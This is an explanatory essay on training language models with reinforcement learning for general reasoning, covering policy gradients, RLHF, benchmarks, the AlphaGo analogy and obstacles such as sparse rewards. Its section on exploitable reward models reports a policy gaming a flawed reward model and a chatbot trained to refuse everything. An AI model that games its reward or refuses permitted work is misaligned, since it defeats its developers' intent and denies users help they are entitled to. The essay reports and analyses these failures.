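# Combining reinforcement learning with language models to get general reasoning

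## What do reinforcement learning and language models each do?

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The method combines two lines of AI research that had produced very different systems. RL, in which a program learns from scores on its own attempts, had led to programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Language models, which learn by predicting text, could attempt almost any task that can be put into words, but often failed at problems that take many steps. Around 2024, many researchers argued that training a language model with RL would produce a system that reasons well across subjects.

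### Reinforcement learning

In RL a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on training language models introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is a number that is positive when the room stays near the target temperature. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A very simple policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A rollout is one attempt from start to finish. Actions within a rollout usually affect one another. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, so a bad early push can lose it many points later.

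These terms also apply to a language model. The policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus what the model has written so far, each action is the next piece of text, and a rollout is a whole answer. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer.

Most RL on language models uses policy-gradient methods. Their central idea, in OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material, is to push up the probability of actions that lead to a high total reward and push down the probability of actions that lead to a low one. For a single attempt the basic rule is:

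Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

- x is the prompt, and y is the attempt that the policy wrote in reply.
- θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and Δθ for the change that training makes to them.
- πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters, gives to writing y after x.
- ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is a gradient: the direction in which to move the parameters so that the logarithm of that probability rises fastest.
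- r is the reward for the attempt, and b is the baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected.
- α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this form to REINFORCE, an algorithm the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. If the policy has lately answered a question correctly a quarter of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the baseline is 0.25. A correct attempt then gets a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes slightly less likely. On a question that the policy answers correctly nine times in ten, a correct answer gets only +0.1 and a wrong one gets −0.9.

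The logarithm makes it possible to estimate the gradient of the expected reward from a sample of attempts. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum, over every possible attempt, of its probability times its reward. Nobody can list every possible attempt, but the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is an average over attempts drawn from the policy. To estimate this average, the policy writes some answers, and the rule is applied to each answer and its score. The estimate is noisy when the sample is small, and Lambert explains that the baseline b reduces the noise. The baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the attempt, because probabilities always add up to one and the extra terms therefore cancel.

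When the policy is a language model, the rule needs only a score for each attempt, so the trainer can use any procedure that returns one and does not have to supply example answers. But the policy can be rewarded only for what it happens to try. OpenAI warns that a policy typically becomes less random during training, because the rule favours rewards the policy has already found, and that it can get stuck on a method that is good but not the best.

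### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. According to Lambert, modern models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens from the web, books, code and other documents.

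*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) argues that learning to predict text can teach a model more than fluent prose, because ordinary text contains many tasks along with their solutions. For example, the web pages collected to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, included a French phrase about patents followed by the words "translated to English" and then the translation. To predict the translation well, a model has to be able to translate. Similarly, it has to answer questions to predict the answers that follow them, and summarize articles to predict their summaries. Since the description of a task is also text, one model can do all of these tasks without a separate design for each. Radford and colleagues hoped to build "competent generalists" rather than the "narrow experts" that machine learning produced at the time.

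On a reading-comprehension test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 or more training examples. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 every task as text and never changed its parameters. The prompt held either an instruction alone (zero-shot) or an instruction with solved examples, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat those of systems that were trained specially for the quiz and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. GPT-3 did poorly on some other tests, including one on judging whether one statement follows from another.

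By 2023, language models did well on a wide range of tests but had obvious weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on dozens of exams written for people, for which the company had done no special training. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for high-school students, it scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles from the practice site Leetcode. GPT-4 generally did better on tests of knowledge than on multi-step problems, although it did badly on English literature and well on SAT mathematics. Most of its worst results were in competition mathematics and programming.

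Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences.

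### Chain of thought and test-time compute

A model that answers a word problem immediately has to work out the result in the computation for a token or two. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models do much better if they first write out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In the paper's first example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved problem that gave only the final answer, the model answered 27. When the solved problem also showed its working, the same model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

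With only eight worked examples of this kind, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The method more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K for the largest GPT and PaLM models, but the gain was tiny or negative on problems that need a single step. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. Solved examples later proved optional, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough to prompt a chain of thought.

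Wei and colleagues also tested why chain-of-thought prompting works. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. In another, it gave the answer before the reasoning. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly. So the benefit comes from later tokens building on what earlier ones worked out, not just from writing more tokens or recalling relevant knowledge. The chains were still unreliable. Of 50 wrong answers the researchers read, 54% came from chains with major errors of understanding or coherence. Prompting can get a model to write a chain of thought, but it doesn't make the model better at writing one.

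Chain of thought is the main example of test-time compute (also called inference-time compute), which is the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than to train. A model does a roughly similar amount of computation for each token, so a chain of a thousand tokens takes far more computation than a one-word reply. Another way to use test-time compute is to generate many answers to the same question and take the most common one. Lambert notes that additional tokens are wasted energy unless they come with better results.

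### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Language models already had a form of RL by 2022. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that imitates people's judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became standard, and used it to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

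1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score such that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer.
3. The researchers then used RL to raise the scores of the model's answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

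Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

RLHF mostly trained the model's manner of answering, because the reward measured what people liked in an answer, including its tone, format and how well it followed the request. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no right answer. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Their preferences also affected how the model answered. InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

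OpenAI found that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after, and concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers had to mix pretraining text back in to recover most of the loss. Still, RLHF changes a little more than manner. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), and Lambert credits RLHF with a small gain in capabilities alongside the change in style. But the reward model in RLHF has no independent way to check whether a long calculation is right, whereas RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the answer.

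### What the common tests measure

Research on reasoning models relies heavily on five tests.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AIME | High-school competition mathematics: 15 hard problems a paper, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer |
| MATH | A broader set of 12,500 competition problems, from fairly easy to hard, each with a definite final answer |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry: 198 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search |
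| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 school, university and professional subjects, in multiple-choice form |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming: a rating, similar to a chess rating, from contests in which programs must pass hidden tests |

The multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond and MMLU have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in OpenAI's tests and had a Codeforces rating of 392, which put it below the 5th percentile of human competitors. A score on any public test can be too high if the training text included the questions. OpenAI found a minority of its exam questions in the training text, scored each exam with and without them, and reported the lower figure.

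## What was the argument for combining them?

The case for training language models with RL had three premises:

1. Where a reliable reward exists, RL can take a competent system past human level.
2. The systems trained this way stayed narrow, because each one learned a single task with its own set of possible actions, and needed an enormous amount of practice.
3. Language models are moderately competent at a very large number of tasks, and they handle all of them through one interface, text.

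RL on text should therefore produce a system with the depth of AlphaGo and the breadth of a chatbot.

Two prominent statements of this argument came before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. In the February 2024 podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of Google DeepMind whether language models could use tree search, as AlphaGo had. Hassabis called this "a super promising direction" and said DeepMind was working on "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms" on top of large models. Misha Laskin, a former DeepMind researcher who had recently co-founded Reflection AI, made the argument in terms of breadth and depth that July in Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. He called AlphaGo probably the deepest agent anyone had built, though it could not play tic-tac-toe. He said ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were very broad but could not handle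 complex tasks reliably.

The OpenAI researchers Noam Brown and Hunter Lightman gave their version of the argument in autumn 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. By then o1 was out, so they were partly explaining an existing result. Brown had expressed some of these views earlier, in Imbue's February 2023 podcast episode *Noam Brown, FAIR*. He said that researchers had found ways to use extra computation during play in poker and Go, but that these were "relatively domain specific", and that a truly general way would make much more possible. Ioannis Antonoglou, an AlphaGo engineer and Laskin's co-founder, made much the same argument in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* in January 2025, four months after o1 came out.

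### Superhuman play from a reliable reward

AlphaGo is the main evidence that RL can take a system past human level. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind built it. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then had it play against itself and used policy-gradient RL to make the winning side's moves more likely. A second network, the value network, learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search used the policy network to pick promising continuations and the value network to evaluate the positions they led to. In March 2016 this system beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

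Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict expert moves. That network was better at predicting what a professional would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. Learning from wins and losses can make a system better than human experts, which training only to imitate them is unlikely to do.

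Much of this strength came from search. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, but only 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most likely, without searching. A player 200 Elo points ahead wins about 75% of games, so a player 2,130 points behind would almost never win. The network alone was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion (3,144), and much weaker than the version that beat Lee (3,739). Brown told Sequoia Capital that people had underrated the importance of search at the time. He said AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move, and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly. Language models in early 2024 were still answering more or less instantly.

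Two video-game programs extended the result beyond board games. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side can only partly see. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although human teams had abandoned more than 40% of the games it won. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, which is outstanding but short of beating the best players in the world.

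The Dota result also shows that a "reliable reward" can take a lot of work to design. The goal was to win, but a game lasts about 20,000 steps, and the final result gives little information about any single step. The team therefore used its knowledge of the game to add smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found that these mattered for successful training.

### Why the game programs stayed narrow

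Laskin told Sequoia Capital that RL research had felt stuck after these successes. Researchers had set out to build general superhuman agents, but the superhuman agents they built were very narrow. If one task took 6 billion steps of practice, nobody could see where the data for all the other tasks would come from.

OpenAI Five shows how much time and computation training could take, and how narrow the resulting skill was. At each step it chose from between 8,000 and 80,000 actions, none of which had any meaning outside Dota. It could play 17 of the game's 117 characters. Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. When the game's publisher changed the rules, or the team changed what the program could see or do, the old network often no longer fitted. Berner and colleagues developed techniques they called surgery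 to transfer the learned skill to a modified network, and used them more than twenty times. One new version of the game came out eight days before the match with the champions. The skill could not be transferred to algebra, because the network had no inputs or outputs for it.

AlphaZero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, was a partial exception. It used one learning algorithm and one network design for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. But only the method was general, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and skill at chess did not help with Go. Its search method, Monte Carlo tree search, was also limited. As Brown pointed out, it works well in Go but not in poker, where players cannot see one another's cards.

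### Language models as the starting point

Language models offered a way around both problems. Laskin described the internet as a massive multitask dataset, and Radford and colleagues had made a similar argument for GPT-2 in 2019. Lightman stressed that OpenAI now had a way "to do reinforcement learning on this general interface", meaning text. An integral, a computer program and a legal question can all be written in the same tokens, so a developer can train the same policy on all of them without designing new actions for each.

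Laskin took AlphaGo as the template for reducing the amount of practice needed. AlphaGo's network first became "pretty good" at Go by imitating human players, and was then trained with RL. In his view, pretraining is the same imitation phase, except that it makes the model pretty good at everything. That matters because RL can only reinforce what a system sometimes gets right. Laskin noted that coding agents built by prompting a language model were solving about 13% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software issues, and thought this was enough for RL to work with. Similarly, Brown said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* in June 2025 that applying the same training to GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing, because a model needs some ability before extra thinking can help it.

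What language models lacked was reliability over many steps. If a task has n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, then its chance of getting through the whole task without an error is:

P(success) = pⁿ

A model that is 95% accurate at each step completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time, while one that is 99% accurate completes it about 82% of the time. So a modest improvement in accuracy per step can make a long task feasible. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Antonoglou thought the best route to reliability was to make models that notice and correct their mistakes.

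AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are obvious counterexamples to this template, since both outperformed AlphaGo without training on human games. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, asked Laskin whether this meant pretraining was unnecessary. Laskin replied that Go was a special case, because a game ends fairly quickly with a clear result, and that DeepMind had never released a version of AlphaStar that learned from scratch. AlphaStar did depend on imitating human games. Google DeepMind (2019) reported that after this imitation, and before any RL, it beat StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time.

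OpenAI Five learned a long and complicated game from self-play, which is a counterexample to the claim that imitation is indispensable. But its developers had to script some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items, and design extra rewards. The evidence from games therefore suggests only that imitation saves a great deal of effort. Hassabis similarly held that a system could in theory learn everything from scratch, but that using the knowledge already on the web was by far the quickest way.

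### Search around the model or inside it

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Sutton named two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows: search and learning. Drawing on the essay, Laskin explained that AlphaGo had combined the two, while language models had scaled up learning but had no comparable way to search. Many researchers agreed that the models needed search, but they had two different designs in mind.

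One was to put an explicit search program around the model, as in AlphaGo. In AlphaGo Zero, the program explores a tree of possible games. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P / (1 + N)

- Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move.
- P is the probability that the network gives to the move.
- N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
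- c is a factor that is the same for every move in that position.

The search therefore begins with moves the network rates highly and shifts towards those that turn out well. During training, AlphaGo Zero repeated this 1,600 times for each move. The search usually picked much stronger moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices. The next search then started from a better network. Antonoglou saw the same loop in attempts to improve language models, where researchers let the model plan, pick out its best results, and train it to imitate them.

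A good network also reduces the amount of search needed. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Hassabis expected something similar for large models, with a more accurate model of the world needing less search.

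Text is much harder to search than a board game. Go offers about 250 legal moves in a typical position, while a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so the designer has to decide what counts as a "move". The program also has to evaluate unfinished work. AlphaGo had a value network trained on a huge number of finished games, but nothing as dependable existed for a half-written proof or essay. Laskin compared this to chess, where a player with poor judgment gains nothing by planning ten moves ahead. Patel also raised the amount of computation required, because the search has to run a large model at every node of the tree.

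The other design was to train the model to search within its own chain of thought, without an outside program. The model writes one long text, and RL rewards it if the final answer is correct. In that text, the model can try an approach, check it and go back to an earlier step. If these behaviors lead to correct answers more often, training makes them more likely. The policy-gradient rule works as before, and developers don't have to define a move or score unfinished work. But they give up control over what the model explores, and its search isn't guaranteed to be systematic.

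OpenAI chose this second design for o1. Brown said that, unlike tree search, its way of thinking for longer was "quite general" and could be used in many subjects. So o1 supported the premises Hassabis and Laskin had relied on, but it did not use the AlphaZero-like planning Hassabis had described. Brown said in 2025 that developers had previously built elaborate systems that called models such as GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning, and that reasoning models had made those systems unnecessary and sometimes harmful. This fits Sutton's essay, in which he recommends search but warns against building in people's ideas of how thinking works.

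### The missing premise

The three premises show at most that RL can make a language model very good at text tasks that have a reliable reward. They establish the conclusion about general reasoning only if most subjects can be given such a reward, or if what a model learns in subjects that have one carries over to the rest.

Laskin acknowledged that agents lack a ground-truth reward and called this the "fundamental problem" for them. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and if a reward model judges the work, the policy soon learns to exploit the model's errors. He said other developers were training on mathematics and code in the hope that the result would generalize, which did not address the problem "head on". He wanted a recipe that would work for any category of task, which would require a way to check the results in each.

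Hassabis, one of the approach's strongest advocates, put more weight on skills carrying over from one domain to others, which the approach needed to produce general reasoning. In early 2024, he told Patel that making a large model better at coding can improve its general reasoning, but that he "would like a lot more evidence" of such transfer. He agreed that rewards are harder to define outside games, though he thought that scientific problems usually allow some way to specify the goal.

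Brown described the difficulty as a gap between generating an answer and verifying it. A Sudoku puzzle is hard to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. Someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan will find it as hard to verify as to name, and thinking longer does not help. Other problems fall between these extremes. When an interviewer asked whether the same method would work across the whole range, Lightman answered that OpenAI was learning about the limits of its approach from what users found o1 could and could not do.

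The evidence for the first premise also has a weakness, because AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five all learned competitive games. When a program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the practice never becomes too easy or hopelessly hard. Brown told Latent Space that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play also converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In chess and Go, this is what a player wants. Mathematics has no opponent, so someone has to supply problems of suitable difficulty. It also has no equivalent guarantee, and Brown expected the same kind of self-play to produce "really weird behavior" there. The record in games therefore made superhuman results in other checkable subjects plausible, but could not show that they would follow.

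### Rival views

Some researchers thought that pretraining alone would be enough if models kept growing. Brown recalled arguing against this in late 2021, over a meal with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Brown argued that larger models would keep improving but would become unaffordable before they reached superintelligence, unless somebody found a general method of reasoning. Sutskever agreed that something more was needed but thought it might not be very hard to find. Brown had expected it to take a long time, and later said he had been wrong.

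Another concern was running out of internet text. *Situational awareness summarized part 1* describes a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that models could learn more from a smaller amount of good material by studying it, much as AlphaGo had learned by playing itself. According to Brown, many OpenAI researchers were interested in RL because it would make better use of limited data, rather than because it would let models think for longer. Hassabis considered the limits of scaling an open empirical question. His "loose" bet was that progress would need both larger models and new methods, and he said DeepMind split its effort about equally between them.

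Others wanted to drop pretraining and rely on RL from the start. Silver and colleagues had argued in 2017 that human data can cap a system's performance, and AlphaGo Zero was strong evidence for this in Go. Sutton's essay also offers them some support, since he calls for agents that "can discover like we can" and do not merely contain what people have discovered. A language model contains much of what people have discovered. But Brown thought this ideal had misled the field. After AlphaZero, many researchers saw human data as a kind of impurity, which is partly why they overlooked what GPT-style training could do.

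Starting from scratch still has serious backing. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, and the British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026) announced an investment in the company in April 2026. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by another investor, Huang and Lin describe a system that is meant to learn everything from the results of its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. Such a system might not be limited by human knowledge, but it needs useful rewards from its first attempts, even in subjects where a pretrained model would already be fairly competent.

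## Why was general reasoning hard to train?

By 2022, RLHF had combined RL with language models, but nobody had used the combination to train strong general reasoning. One reason was that models rarely solved hard problems, so they earned too few rewards to learn from. For most tasks, developers also had no reward they could trust. When they did have one, a single score at the end of a long answer gave little information about which parts were good.

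### Sparse reward

A policy learns from differences in reward between its attempts. The policy-gradient rule weights each attempt by r − b, its reward minus the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average reward across attempts at a question. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0, so every weight is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. Researchers call this the sparse reward problem. Laskin told Sequoia Capital that if an agent never succeeds, "there's no good behavior to upweight."

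If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and its n attempts are independent, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate p | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.13 | 89% | over 99.9% |

A group size of 16 is realistic, since DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question when it trained R1. The coding agents that Laskin considered good enough to start from had a success rate of roughly 0.13. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would learn nothing from about 98% of its groups of 16.

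When p is very small, the formula is close to n × p. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a small rise in p can therefore make a useful group much more likely. The first successes are the hard part, because training on them produces more. Problems can also be too easy. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the model learns nothing from that group because there is no difference in outcome. At p = 0.9, this happens in about 19% of groups of 16.

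Experiments confirm that RL stalls when a model never succeeds. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed 64 times out of 64, and found that ordinary RL on them brought little or no improvement. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a graph-search task it had never solved. They tried several methods meant to help, including extra rewards along the way and incentives for varied attempts, but none worked. The model eventually solved the task after they added easier versions of it to the training set, without changing the RL algorithm.

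Stronger base models helped most. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose answers grew longer but repetitive, with no meaningful gain on AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size was not the only factor, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with RL alone, scored 15.6% on the same test at the start of training. DeepSeek attributes this score to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text.

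The problem remains for questions at the edge of a model's ability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a base model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 MATH training problems, about 15%. A second model judged attempts and gave partial credit for progress. Its scores distinguished nearly correct attempts from hopeless ones, but on hard problems, training with these scores alone worked less well than training with the answer key. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives the model hints during training so that some attempts succeed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an update rule that puts more weight on hard problems, but a problem without a single correct attempt still contributes nothing.

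### Missing ground truth

Fixed rules determine who wins a game of Go. Checking the result takes very little compute, and the program cannot exploit the check. Laskin said that with this kind of ground-truth reward "you're kind of guaranteed success". That is a little too strong, given how much extra reward design OpenAI Five needed.

Few other tasks come with such a check. Two good editors may disagree about an essay. Testing a business plan means carrying it out, which can take years, and a good plan can still fail through bad luck. Programmers can test computer code, but tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a sorting program can pass ten tests and still crash on an empty list.

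Even in mathematics, a program can easily check only certain kinds of work. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 26,000 mathematics questions, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. It left out proofs because they are hard to check. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but people write most mathematics in ordinary prose. Checking only the final answer also ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns full marks. Guessing is a larger risk in the 22,000 science questions DeepSeek used, which were multiple-choice with four to eight options.

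Good tests for code can take a lot of work to create. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests. It had a language model write programs to generate test inputs, then threw out any test that known correct solutions failed. From the rest, it kept tests that caught known incorrect solutions. Contest sites have the stock of right and wrong solutions that this method requires, but most software projects don't.

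Developers of the first reasoning models mostly avoided the problem by training on questions with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* still describes RL on tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, as an open challenge.

### Exploitable reward models

When no program can check an answer, developers can score it with a reward model, as in RLHF. But reward models make mistakes, and RL reinforces an overrated answer as strongly as one that deserves the same score.

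Laskin gave the example of a chatbot that should decline some sensitive requests. Its developers add polite refusals to the reward model's training data and mark them as good, but forget to include examples where the chatbot rightly answers a sensitive question. The reward model may then learn that refusing is always good. During RL, the chatbot happens to refuse a question, gets a high score and starts refusing more often. It can end up refusing everything.

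Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can push a policy against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and picked the better one in each, for 100,000 pairs.
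2. The researchers used these choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a language model against one of the proxies. They did this either with RL or with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite.
4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

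Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

RL: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

- R is the average gold score, set to 0 for the model before optimization.
- d measures how far optimization has moved the model from where it began. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it.

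The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero, which is at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. Past the peak, more optimization makes the answers worse. According to the formulas, all of the gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for RL. The RL formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results well for n up to 60,000.

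Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, a proxy was hardly better than chance. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but this did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

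Gao and colleagues think quality falls, instead of just leveling off, mainly because the policy produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where the extra length helps. If the proxy's score were instead the gold score plus random noise, optimization would waste some effort on the noise, but under fairly mild assumptions the gold score would still rise.

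The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out the errors human raters can make by preferring answers that merely look good. Still, the main pattern has held up in related settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and the RL formula fitted those results too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as the closest precedent for its own work.

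When DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness while training R1, the reward went up but performance on Codeforces went down. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage. For mathematics, code and logic, it checked answers with fixed rules instead of a learned reward model.

Where such rules are unavailable, developers can retrain the reward model on fresh judgments as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k rounds would add β d ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same across rounds. Retraining reduces the problem, but each round requires new judgments and more computation.

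### Credit assignment and compounding errors

Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution and gets the right answer. It may have spent 4,000 of those tokens on an approach that failed. Working out which parts of the solution contributed to the answer is called credit assignment, and it is hard to do from a single final score.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the reward for the token at position t of an answer with T tokens as:

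rₜ = 0 for t < T, and rₜ = r(x, y) for t = T

Here r(x, y) is the score of the whole answer y to the prompt x. RL usually credits each token with all the reward that comes after it, and the only reward comes at the end, so every token gets the same credit. The policy-gradient rule then changes the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the 4,000 wasted tokens get the same weight as the step that solved the problem. If a model uses the right method but makes an arithmetic mistake in the last line, training makes the whole solution less likely, including the method.

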